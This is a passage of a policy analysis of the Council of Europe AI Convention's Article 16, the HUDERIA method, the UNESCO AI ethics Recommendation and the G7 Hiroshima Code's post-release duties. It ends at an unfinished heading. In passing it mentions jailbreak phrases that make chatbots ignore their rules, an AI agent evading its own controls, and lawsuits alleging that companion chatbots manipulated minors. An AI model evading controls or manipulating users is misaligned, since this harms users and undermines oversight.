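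The commentary also leaves open who does the assessing. Under paragraph 107, a Party may work at the regulatory level, by sorting types of system into risk categories, at the operational level, by making developers and users assess their own systems, or at both. It may limit the operational duties to predefined categories and adjust them to what smaller companies can manage. A Party could therefore require assessments for welfare tools but not for customer service chatbots. The drafters wanted a "uniform approach" with concrete and objective criteria, but in the same passage they left the regulatory choices to each Party, so any uniformity will depend on governments copying one another.

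After a system is released, the most important part of Article 16 is the requirement to repeat the assessment. The drafters regarded the initial assessment as the first step in a much longer process, because both the system and the conditions around it change. If a new law doubles the number of people who can claim a benefit, a city's welfare tool will be used on applicants unlike those in its training data, and the old assessment will no longer describe the risks. The wording on testing after significant modification does not clearly apply, because nobody has modified the tool, but the duties to monitor and reassess do. If the tool depends on another company's model, the supplier may replace that model overnight, and the city can retest the tool only if somebody tells it about the change. Article 16 does not mention such notices, so a Party that took the testing clause seriously would need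 a rule on them.

Under paragraph 109, technical documents and records of risks and harm should be regularly updated, and where appropriate the documentation may include public reporting of harm. Testing "may include providing independent auditors with access to aspects of artificial intelligence systems". "Aspects" could mean the model's weights and training records, or it could mean an ordinary user account and a summary of the company's own results. An auditor with only a user account and a summary could find many faults in a chatbot's answers but would learn little about how the company had trained it or which earlier warnings it had ignored.

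When monitoring reveals harm, Article 16(3) requires measures that "seek to ensure" an adequate response, and the record of what happened should inform risk management. Stoyanova criticises Article 16 for switching between risks, risks to human rights, adverse impacts, and actual and potential impacts without explaining how they differ. This could matter in a dispute, for example over whether a Party must act on a risk that has not yet harmed anyone. Paragraph 1 helps to answer that question because it covers prevention and potential impacts, but it sets no deadline or standard of proof.

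Under Article 16(4), each Party "shall assess the need" to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, or take some other measure, where it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The assessment is mandatory only once the Party itself considers a use incompatible, and the Party can then choose a measure short of a ban. Because the clause covers uses of AI, it fits a ban on emotion recognition in schools better than a halt to the release of a particular model.

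The earliest draft went further and would have banned some systems directly, and others where no measure could reduce an unacceptable risk. The commentary on the adopted version advises Parties to consider a ban only for unacceptable risks, to examine first whether they can reduce the risk another way, and to consult the public. It also recommends review procedures, so that a government can lift a ban once safeguards improve or extend it when new practices appear. This is sensible advice for a government that already wants to act, but there is little in it to force a reluctant government to decide.

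### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method

Since Article 16 prescribes no method of assessment, the Council of Europe has developed one called HUDERIA (Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment). The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The current version is the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which public bodies and companies may use in whole or in part. It is not binding, and it is expressly neither an aid to interpreting the Convention nor a means of implementing it. A Party that made every agency follow it would therefore still have to show separately that it had met Article 16.

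The method has four parts, followed by repeated review. The first is a context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA. A team first records what the system is for, what data it uses, whom it may affect and who is responsible for it at each stage. It then goes through lists of risk factors in the system's setting, design and deployment. One factor is how many people the system could reach, with examples ranging from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to a national identity platform with over 50 million users. The team also considers whether children are likely to use the system, whether its operators can recognise a failure, and whether staff have come to rely on it so heavily that they don't really supervise it.

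The team next lists possible harms, using a catalogue of seventeen areas of concern such as privacy, education and the rule of law. Finally it sorts the system by risk. A system with little or no likely impact needs no further work. For other systems, the team also answers the method's "zero questions", such as whether an existing process without AI would solve the problem better. It may then decide not to build or use the system.

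The scoring combines probability with three variables that make up severity. Scale is the seriousness of the harm, scope covers the number of people affected and how long the effects last, and reversibility is how far the victims can be restored to their earlier situation. The method has no fixed formula for combining the four variables, and a team may use numbers, a matrix or a set of rules.

The outcome can depend on how a team combines the four risk variables. Suppose a team scores scale, scope, reversibility and probability from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and multiplies the scores. A rare, irreversible injury to a handful of people might score 5, 1, 5 and 1, which makes 25. A trivial error that reaches almost everyone and takes a minute to correct might score 1, 5, 1 and 5, which is also 25. A team that sends any grave and irreversible harm to a full assessment would treat the two cases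 very differently. HUDERIA allows both procedures. It suggests that a scoring method may take into account both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, but it leaves the weighting to the authorities or the project team.

The second part, stakeholder engagement, is optional. The team identifies the groups the system may affect, considers how its own members' backgrounds could lead them to miss some problems, sets objectives, chooses a form of consultation and carries it out. In the third part, the risk and impact assessment, the team reviews its list of harms, looks for any it has missed, asks how each could happen, and scores them again in more depth. It also has to consider which groups would suffer most, because one claimant may lose her home over a mistake that another could cope with.

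The fourth part is a mitigation plan. The team should first try to avoid a harm by changing the system or its use, then to reduce it, then to restore the people affected to their earlier position, and only as a last resort to compensate them. Only the first two options are relevant before release, but all four may be necessary at once afterwards. The plan also states who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how affected people can obtain a remedy.

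Review then continues until the system is retired. Reasons to reopen the assessment include new data, a security weakness, a harmful incident, a change in the law and a shift in how people behave. Reviews may need to be more frequent when conditions change quickly, but HUDERIA sets no interval and does not list events that always require a review. An organisation that promised to review "regularly" and did so every three years could still claim to follow the method.

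HUDERIA is recent and incomplete. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, the Committee of Ministers approved the methodology on 26 February 2025 and the COBRA materials on 25 February 2026. However, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) records only that the ministers' deputies "took note of" the materials. The combined volume, published in April 2026, still lacked the guidance on roles and responsibilities and the tools for consulting affected people. A Council of Europe committee, the CDNET, was due to write both during 2026.

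There is little evidence so far of HUDERIA's use. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* mentions pilots that were to inform an update in early 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that experts and practitioners met in Strasbourg that February to discuss applying the method. In April the CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers, and several said they use HUDERIA or draw on it, according to a Council of Europe (2026) meeting report. The Council of Europe also planned a training course for 40 people from 20 local and regional authorities, which fundsforNGOs advertised with a deadline of July 2026. These activities show interest, mostly among people who already work with the Council of Europe. Published assessments of systems in daily use would be better evidence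 that the method changes decisions.

### A hypothetical case: a companion chatbot used by minors

The lawsuits against Character.AI, an American service on which users talk to invented characters, give an idea of what these duties would mean in practice. This is hypothetical, since the Convention is not in force and no court has applied it to a chatbot.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversation with the service's characters. Her complaint alleged that the company had designed the product in a way that made minors dependent on it, that characters had drawn the boy into sexual conversations, and that one had presented itself as a therapist. Two families in Texas sued that December over harm to their children. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed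 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In October the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026 the companies and several families told the courts they had agreed to settle, so the allegations never went to trial.

Suppose a similar service operates in a country that has ratified the Convention and, as Norway has declared it will, applies Chapters II to VI to companies. The government would need some system of risk management that covers the service, monitors it for harm and records the risks for as long as people use it. Under Article 18, the government must also take due account of children's specific needs and vulnerabilities. A parent who found disturbing conversations on a child's phone should be able to complain to an authority. If the service could significantly affect human rights, which would be hard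 to deny after a death, that authority should also be able to obtain documents about how the service treats minors.

The company would also have to be held responsible in some way. The Florida case suggests that ordinary liability law might be enough for Article 9, since the judge let the claims go ahead although they rested on general law rather than an AI statute. A Party with similar law could "maintain" it and add nothing, but it would then rely on bereaved families to sue, usually long after the harm.

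Other duties fit a companion chatbot poorly. Article 14's information provisions mainly concern contesting decisions, and keeping a teenager talking until three in the morning is not a decision about him. The article also covers contesting "the use of the system itself", but only "where relevant and appropriate". The notice in Article 15(2) would probably achieve little, because Character.AI already displayed a reminder in its chats that what the characters said was made up, and this did not prevent the attachment that Garcia described.

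The drafters address the problem more directly in their remarks on Article 7, where they warn against presenting AI systems as human in a way that interferes with human dignity and mention such systems' capacity "for imitation and manipulation". HUDERIA's catalogue notes that children are less able than adults to recognise manipulation or to understand that they are talking to a machine. Neither passage is binding or sets a rule on design.

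No article of the convention requires a minimum age or an age check. None requires the company to detect messages about self-harm and refer the user to a crisis line, or to report a death to the authorities. Under the convention, the government could also decide that testing before release was not "appropriate" for an entertainment product, and that its auditors did not need access to the model. If it concluded that companion chatbots for minors are compatible with human rights, it would not have to consider a ban.

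The best argument against such inaction is Article 1(2), which requires measures to reflect the severity and probability of harm. No harm is more severe or irreversible than the death of a child, so a government that knew of several cases and still relied on a disclaimer would struggle to call its measures adequate. The argument is much weaker before the first known death, when the probability of harm is uncertain and the company holds most of the evidence. The outcome would then depend on how seriously the government had taken its duty to monitor. Article 16 would allow it simply to collect complaints, which would tell it what parents had noticed. It would also allow the government to require the company to search its conversation records for signs of distress among young users, subject to privacy law, which might uncover the danger months earlier.

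## What the UNESCO Recommendation asks of states and users

The Convention has no article on companion chatbots, but the UNESCO Recommendation gives advice on them. Under paragraph 125, member states should develop guidelines on how people interact with robots, with particular attention to "chatbots and companion robots for children and adults". Paragraph 124 calls for research on harm to mental health, including addiction. The Recommendation also covers private companies, without giving states a choice. It has no exemption for unreleased systems or for national security, although paragraph 1 limits it to issues within UNESCO's mandate.

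### What a UNESCO recommendation is

*Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, a UNESCO working document from the drafting stage, defines a recommendation as a text in which the General Conference formulates principles and norms on a subject and invites member states to take legislative or other steps. A UNESCO convention, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it. The General Conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation.

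The Recommendation's content is voluntary, but UNESCO membership brings two procedural duties. Article IV of UNESCO's constitution (English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1973) requires each member state to submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so governments had until November 2022 to put the AI text before a parliament, ministry or other body able to act on it. States must also report on what they have done, and the General Conference considers those reports.

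All member states must also report on three UNESCO recommendations about culture, although those texts are not legally binding, according to a UNESCO evaluation (2024). A government can therefore decline to follow a recommendation without breaking a commitment, but it must still report on it.

### States, companies and users

The Recommendation counts end-users as "AI actors", so some of its provisions look odd when applied to them. Under paragraph 40, AI actors should commit to making the algorithms they develop explainable, which a student using a chatbot can hardly do. Paragraph 42 solves most of this problem by tying responsibility to each actor's role. The student might be responsible for passing on a chatbot's false accusation about a classmate, while an employer who screens applicants with the same chatbot should also check for discrimination under paragraph 29.

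Many of the principles do not specify who should carry them out. Paragraph 27, for example, states only that safety risks "should be avoided". Paragraph 9 addresses this in general terms, stating that all actors in the lifecycle should respect the values and principles. The table shows who should act on the main provisions about release and use.

| Paragraph | Provision | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
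| 25 | Do no more with AI than a legitimate aim requires; assess risks where harm is possible | Everyone, through paragraph 9 |
| 26 | No social scoring or mass surveillance; a human decides where effects are irreversible | Everyone, through paragraph 9 |
| 27 | Prevent and remove safety risks and weaknesses to attack | Everyone, through paragraph 9 |
| 35 | Make sure that a person or legal entity is always responsible | States |
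| 36 | As a rule, do not leave life-and-death decisions to AI | Everyone, through paragraph 9 |
| 38 | Tell users about AI; give reasons for decisions and a chance to contest them | Companies and public bodies |
| 42 | Accept responsibility according to one's role | States and all AI actors |
| 50, 53 | Create a framework for impact assessments | States |
| 51 | Test risky systems before release | AI actors, mainly developers |
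| 52 | Monitor all phases of the lifecycle | States and companies |
| 55 | Investigate and redress harm | States |
| 62 | Have authorities monitor sensitive systems that the state buys | States |
| 127 | Let users recognise an AI system, refuse it and ask for a human | States |

A company has no legal duty under any of these paragraphs of the Recommendation until a government passes a law, and a government can decide not to. A guide by the UNESCO commissions of Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia therefore goes too far when it describes the text as a means to "ensure" that any organisation, company or person that develops or implements AI does so ethically (UK National Commission for UNESCO's *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*).

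### Proportionality and prohibited uses

Paragraph 26 sets three conditions for using AI. The method must be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, it must not violate human rights, and it must suit the context and have rigorous scientific foundations. A firm that scored job applicants on emotions inferred from their faces would struggle to meet the last condition, because many psychologists dispute that faces reveal emotions reliably.

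Paragraph 57 turns this into a procedure for public authorities. They should assess openly whether AI is appropriate for a task, then which method to use, and then whether using AI would breach the state's human rights obligations. If it would, they should prohibit the use. This is firmer than Article 16(4) of the Convention, which only requires a Party to assess whether a ban is necessary.

Paragraph 26 also states that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) or for mass surveillance. These are the clearest prohibitions in the Recommendation, but it defines neither term. A government with a national network of face-recognition cameras could say that its surveillance is targeted because it searches only for wanted criminals.

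### Human decisions, safety and responsibility

Under paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death or is hard to reverse. Under paragraph 36, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule", which allows exceptions. Some exceptions are unavoidable because a driverless car that is about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for a person to approve the braking. Paragraph 123 is stricter about health care, where states should ensure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that let a program discharge patients without a doctor's review would be acting against this advice.

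The Recommendation gives less detail on safety. Paragraph 27 distinguishes safety risks, meaning unwanted harm, from security risks, meaning vulnerability to attack. The only remedy it describes is better access to good training data, which would do little against someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing customer records. Paragraph 64 is more useful because it proposes that states and international organisations develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can determine how far a system complies. Such standards would give regulators something to check, which Article 12 of the Convention does not, but the paragraph sets no date and assigns the work to no particular body.

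The Recommendation says states should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and paragraph 68 adds that they should not give AI systems legal personality. If an AI agent orders the wrong goods, a court could hold the user, the seller or the developer liable, but not the agent itself. Paragraph 68 leaves the division of liability among them to national law.

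### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Under paragraph 51, AI actors should broadly test systems "identified as potential risks to human rights" before putting them on the market. The paragraph does not specify who identifies these systems. If the developer does, a company could avoid the test by concluding that its product poses no such risk. Testing should include real-world conditions if necessary, which can expose people to harm. For example, if a welfare tool is tested on live applications, some claimants may lose their benefits before anyone has approved the tool.

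Under the Recommendation, states and companies should keep monitoring the algorithms, the data and the people involved after release, especially in public services and where the system interacts directly with users. Paragraph 53 proposes a legal requirement for public authorities to monitor the systems they deploy. Paragraph 56 encourages states to consider certification with regular checks and recertification if necessary. The Recommendation does not specifically call for companies to report serious incidents to an authority. Under paragraph 55, states should investigate harm, but without such reports they might first learn of it from the press.

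Individuals get more from the Recommendation than from the Convention. Anyone whose rights a decision affects should be able to obtain the reasons and put their case to a staff member who can correct it, whether a city or a private firm made the decision. The effect does not have to be significant. A claimant whose benefits stopped because of a faulty score would have a strong case under paragraph 38, but no court would have to hear it unless national law gave her the same right.

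### The Readiness Assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment

On 13 December 2022 in Prague, UNESCO launched its two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice, according to a UNESCO brochure. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is used to assess countries, and the Ethical Impact Assessment to assess AI systems.

In a Readiness Assessment, a government and UNESCO review the country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. They also consult experts and other interested groups. India's assessment drew on more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society (Digital Watch, *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*, 2026). The assessment leads to a report with recommendations, and UNESCO publishes the results on its online observatory.

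The method reveals little about individual systems already in use. It might show that no authority in a country has the power to inspect welfare tools, but it does not inspect the tools. Its findings mostly concern general conditions. For example, UNESCO (2025) reported in a submission to a UN commission that 17% of people in rural Kenya had an internet connection, against 44% in towns. The submission comes closer to systems in use when it discusses Senegal, where farming tools trained only on data from French-speaking urban regions did not work reliably in the countryside.

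According to UNESCO's submission, over 70 countries were carrying out the assessment in November 2025, but this figure does not separate finished assessments from unfinished ones. Results are public for at least eight countries (Chile, India, Cambodia, El Salvador, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa and Indonesia), and the full number is probably higher. Much of the money comes from outside UNESCO's regular budget. Projects financed by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Japan and the European Commission cover 57 countries, if none is counted twice.

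Chile was the first country to complete the assessment. According to UNESCO, its report covers the country's situation, the concerns people raised in a 2023 national consultation, and a plan for institutions, laws and skills. The assessors found that ministries did not coordinate clearly on data quality, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely. Chile had no policy on AI and the environment. Officials also lacked information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities, and there were large gaps in knowledge about how the public sector governed technology. These gaps matter for deployment because a government that does not know how its agencies manage their systems can hardly monitor them.

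According to Indice Latam, the report's main advice was to prioritise laws on data protection and cybersecurity. It also proposed AI strategies for municipalities, retraining for workers, and a specialised body to oversee AI policy and suggest changes to the law. Chile passed laws on both data protection and cybersecurity in 2024. The assessment was at most partly responsible, because the data protection bill had been before Congress since 2017, four years before the Recommendation existed.

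The Ethical Impact Assessment deals much more directly with systems in use. UNESCO's 2021 announcement, reproduced in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, presents it as a tool for countries and companies that develop and deploy AI. Under the Recommendation, an assessment should predict consequences, reduce risks, allow outside review of the system, and let citizens take part. It also includes monitoring after release, so a city that only filled in the forms before launch would not have completed it.

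The Ethical Impact Assessment has a similar purpose to the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, and likewise lacks a public record of results. The European Commission is funding pilots of both UNESCO tools in 18 countries. Until UNESCO or the governments publish completed assessments of working systems, it will be hard to know whether the tool has stopped or changed any of those systems.

### State reporting and effects on national law

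State reporting is the main formal duty attached to the Recommendation, and it has produced little that outsiders can examine. UNESCO said in 2021 that it would ask states to report on AI, but there seems to be no public summary of a completed round. UNESCO's November 2025 submission took its findings about individual countries from the Readiness Assessments, and the 2024 evaluation of state reporting covered only culture.

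Five years after the Recommendation was adopted, UNESCO's director-general said that countries were increasingly turning its principles into policies, strategies and institutions (Ajel, 2026). At the opening of a UNESCO forum in Riyadh on 15 September, the deputy director-general said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (杨, 2026). Both statements could be true, since many countries could be writing strategies while the use of AI grows faster.

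The assessments describe a country's laws but do not show whether the Recommendation changed them. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that El Salvador had data protection and cybersecurity laws when it presented its results. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) reports that Cambodia was still working on such laws and had no final AI strategy. Measuring the Recommendation's effect would require following these countries for several years and comparing them with similar countries that had not taken part, and no study appears to have done this.

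Other programmes would complicate the comparison. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) had completed 26 AI assessments of its own by July 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). If a country adopted an AI law after working with both UNESCO and UNDP, it would be hard to tell which had more influence, or whether the government would have acted anyway.

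Evidence on companies is no more encouraging. In March 2026 UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published a 94-page report on how companies govern AI. The report found significant gaps and warned that adoption was outpacing accountability and ethical safeguards, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report* (2026). These findings give no reason to think that voluntary advice to companies has been enough, though they do not prove that the Recommendation has failed, since nobody knows how companies would have behaved without it.

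### Arguments for and against the text

The best argument for the Recommendation is that countries outside the Convention have accepted it. China, India and Brazil have not signed the Convention, but as UNESCO members they accepted a text that rejects mass surveillance and calls for human control over life-and-death decisions. Campaigners there can quote it to their governments without having to argue that foreign rules should apply. The Recommendation also covers subjects that the Convention omits or barely mentions, such as labour markets, environmental impact and the effect of long-term contact with AI on children.

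The Recommendation had broad support at adoption, but roughly half of UNESCO's member states did not take part in negotiating its wording. About 300 participants, representing 102 member states and others, attended the two negotiating sessions in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). UNESCO had, however, consulted widely beforehand.

Critics point first to the lack of enforcement. Days after UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation, the news agency Inter Press Service noted that they included some known to use AI for mass surveillance (*UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, 2021). These states faced no penalty for continuing. The Recommendation provides no court or complaints procedure and largely leaves monitoring to each government "according to their specific conditions", so the number of states that adopted it is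 poor evidence of how many observe it.

The second criticism is the Recommendation's age. Negotiators finished the text in June 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and it mentions voice assistants and automated translation but not general-purpose models. Its impact assessments suit systems with a known purpose, such as a city chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. The developer of the underlying model cannot assess every use its customers will find. The text is weakest on frontier risks, which it covers mainly in a phrase on malicious uses in paragraph 55.

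Paragraph 2 of the Recommendation deliberately avoids a single definition of AI because any definition would need updating as the technology changed. Some provisions remain relevant, including the right to refuse an AI system that imitates a human, which matters more now that chatbots are fluent enough for people to mistake them for staff. The age of the text is therefore a smaller problem for a hospital or a welfare office than for the developer of a general-purpose model.

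### The US withdrawal from UNESCO

The Trump administration notified UNESCO on 22 July 2025 that the United States would withdraw, effective 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The country remains a full member until then. This is the third US withdrawal, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025).

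The United States was not a member in 2021 either. It attended the negotiations only as an observer and was not among the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023, so the Recommendation will have been addressed to it for about three and a half years.

Since the Recommendation is voluntary, the withdrawal does not end any legal duty for American companies. It does end the US government's obligation to report to UNESCO and its vote on any future revision. Experts cited by Axios expect China to gain influence in the UN system as a result. The withdrawal also weakens paragraph 120, under which developers in countries that have adopted ethical standards on AI should respect those standards when they export to countries without them. An American developer could now reply that its government never adopted the Recommendation and no longer belongs to UNESCO. Its customers'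 governments could still write the same standards into their laws or purchasing contracts.

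## What the G7 Hiroshima Code asks of developers after release, and what they report

The United States is leaving UNESCO, but it helped issue the Code as a G7 member, and the largest American developers have each responded to the Code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists it among the voluntary commitments it is "meeting and working towards". Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have each published a report on their practices under it. These reports are almost as important as the Code because voluntary guidance has more effect when outsiders can see whether companies follow it.

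### What the Code rules out

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks organisations to follow its eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and each organisation judges its own risks. Under the Code's firmest wording, which comes before the list of actions, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists, promote criminal misuse, or do particular harm to people or communities. Nor should they do so in ways that create substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, which the G7 called "not acceptable".

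This is the closest the G7 came to a prohibition. A model that explains how nerve agents work can help both a toxicology student and a poisoner, but the Code sets no threshold, such as a test score or a level of expected harm, above which releasing the model becomes unacceptable. Under the Code, no authority makes that decision, and there is no penalty for a bad one.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, the Code's shorter companion, refers to systems that "enable criminal misuse", while the corresponding sentence in the Code uses "promote". Fraudsters can write emails with almost any capable chatbot, so a literal reading of "enable" would rule out most products on the market. "Promote" sounds more like encouragement, which hardly any developer would admit to. Neither verb fits the common case of a developer who releases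 a model with imperfect safeguards, knowing that some customers will use it to commit crimes.

### Testing against named risks

Under Action 1, developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should test in secure environments and at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", above all before release. They should also keep records of data and decisions so that someone can trace how a fault arose.

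The Code lists seven kinds of risk for developers to examine "as appropriate". The first is that a system makes it easier for people, including non-state groups, to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is offensive cyber capability, such as helping someone find and exploit weaknesses in software. The G7 added that such abilities have defensive uses and that a developer might properly include them in a product. So when a test shows that a model can find software flaws, the developer still has to decide whether to release it, who should have access and under what controls.

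The G7's list of risks has a separate item for models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers now plan for part of this risk, which may have looked speculative in 2023. According to Anthropic, its current safety policy sets thresholds for AI that automates research in fields such as AI development, and reaching one triggers extra safeguards. The other risks on the list are effects on health and safety when a system uses tools, harm to society such as discrimination, threats to democracy, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

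For a model already in use, the weak point of Action 1 is that it calls for testing at "several" checkpoints. The Code sets no interval and does not list events that require a new test. Suppose a developer tests a model before release and, three months later, lets it browse the web and send emails. On a careful reading, the developer should test again. But a developer that ran two checks before release and one a year afterwards could say that it had tested at several checkpoints.

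### Monitoring, transparency reports and incident sharing

Under Action 2, which applies only after release, developers should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and "take appropriate action". They need different methods to detect these problems. An outside researcher may well be the first to find a vulnerability, such as a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its rules. Misuse, such as a customer producing thousands of fake reviews, shows up mainly in patterns of use that only the company can see. The company may learn of an incident from a complaint by someone who has never been a customer.

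The G7 encourages developers to offer outsiders prizes or "bounty systems" for reporting weaknesses responsibly, and to document the incidents that people report to them. This wording is weaker than its wording on monitoring, which it says developers "should" do. A company could notice a series of similar failures and still lack the records to show that they were connected.

Monitoring also works only where the developer can see how the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can scan requests and close accounts, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot see what happens on other people's computers. It can still read public reports, accept complaints and fix the next version. The Code does not distinguish between these cases. One could read "appropriate" to mean that a developer who gives up the ability to monitor should test more thoroughly before release,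 but the G7 did not write that.

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every new significant release and keep it up to date. The report should cover safety evaluations, the system's abilities and limits, its effects on society, and red-teaming results. Each developer decides which releases are significant, so if a company replaces the model behind a chatbot without announcing it and keeps the product's name, customers may have no report on the model they are using.

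Action 4 asks developers to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia. The information includes evaluation results, dangerous abilities (intended or not) and "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". In OECD usage, "AI actors" are people and organisations, so the phrase covers a user who tries to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An AI agent that evaded its own controls would fit better under unintended dangerous abilities. In both cases, the Code asks developers to inform public authorities only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows between 2 and 15 days for serious incidents.

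### Policies, security and labels

Under Action 5, on governance, developers should adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, update them regularly, and train staff to follow them. A published policy gives outsiders a commitment to hold the company to. If the policy states that the company will not release a model above a certain risk level, a journalist can ask whether the next model exceeds that level.

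Action 6, on security, is firmer than much of the Code. Developers should store model weights in a secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of theft and unauthorized release. They should also have a way to detect insiders who misuse their access. This wording is more specific than Article 12 of the Council of Europe's Convention. Security still matters after release, because someone who stole the weights of a model offered through a website could run it without the developer's monitoring.

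Action 7 covers provenance, or where a piece of content came from. Where technically feasible, developers should mark what their systems produce, for example with a watermark, and offer tools that let people check for the mark. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. A newspaper editor could then learn that a company's image generator had made an image, without learning who asked for it. This would not work for images from developers that add no mark.

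The remaining actions have less to do with deployment. They concern safety research (Action 8), AI for problems such as climate change and health (Action 9), international technical standards (Action 10), and data quality and the protection of personal data and copyright (Action 11). Action 11 does include tests to stop a system from revealing confidential data, which a developer might need to repeat once customers start uploading their own files.

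### The principles for deployers and users

The Code addresses developers, but many failures begin with the organisation that deploys a system. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers agreed a wider package that also covers deployers and users. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the package consists of an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the Code, and joint projects.

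The G7's main addition is the two-page *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which extends the eleven principles for developers to everyone involved in advanced AI "when and as relevant and appropriate". The headings of those eleven principles match the Code's actions almost word for word. The G7 accepted that some parts can be carried out only by developers. It also added "provision" to the stages covered, which brings in companies that sell access to models they did not build.

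Under a new twelfth principle, all actors should look for ways to improve their own and, where appropriate, others' digital literacy, including their understanding of how advanced AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. The G7 also encourages them to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

The principles don't assign tasks by role, so readers must work out who should do what. For example, a hospital that licenses a language model to summarise patients' notes cannot test whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and it has no access to the weights. It can check the summaries for errors, keep patients' data secure, write a policy on when doctors may rely on the tool, and tell the supplier when a summary leaves out an allergy. The supplier should listen to such reports and share what it learns with other hospitals. A doctor who uses the tool has the least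 to do under the text, and should learn what it gets wrong and report problems.

The phrase "relevant and appropriate" lets each actor leave the work to another. The G7 set no rule for a case where the hospital assumes that the developer tests for missing allergies, and the developer assumes that a hospital would check a medical product before relying on it.

### How the OECD reporting framework works

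In the Code, the G7 promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. G7 ministers took up this commitment in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, and G7 leaders backed it again at their Apulia summit that year. The G7 gave this work to the OECD. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

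The OECD launched its framework for monitoring how the code is applied at the AI summit in Paris on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had pledged to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body), or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Participants answer every question, confirm that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least once a year. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

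The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the form, had 39 questions in seven sections. Five of them dealt directly with incidents. Question 1(d) asked for a yes or no on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks. Question 2(h) asked how it deals with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, "including after the deployment" of its systems. Three questions in the fourth section asked whether it documents its response to incidents, how it shares information about them, and whether it reports them publicly. An organisation could answer all five without mentioning a single incident. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the whole form would take about three to four hours. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

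Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. Organisations that take part may appear under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

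Removal from the brand page is the only sanction. The OECD may remove an organisation that turns out to be in an ineligible country, goes more than a year without submitting a new report, or ignores a request for more information. It may also remove one that gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that is "not in line with its submission". This last ground gives the scheme some force in principle, because it ties a company's conduct to what it reported. But the OECD has no inspectors, so it would need a journalist, a former employee or a regulator to find any discrepancy between the two.

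### The 2026 revision

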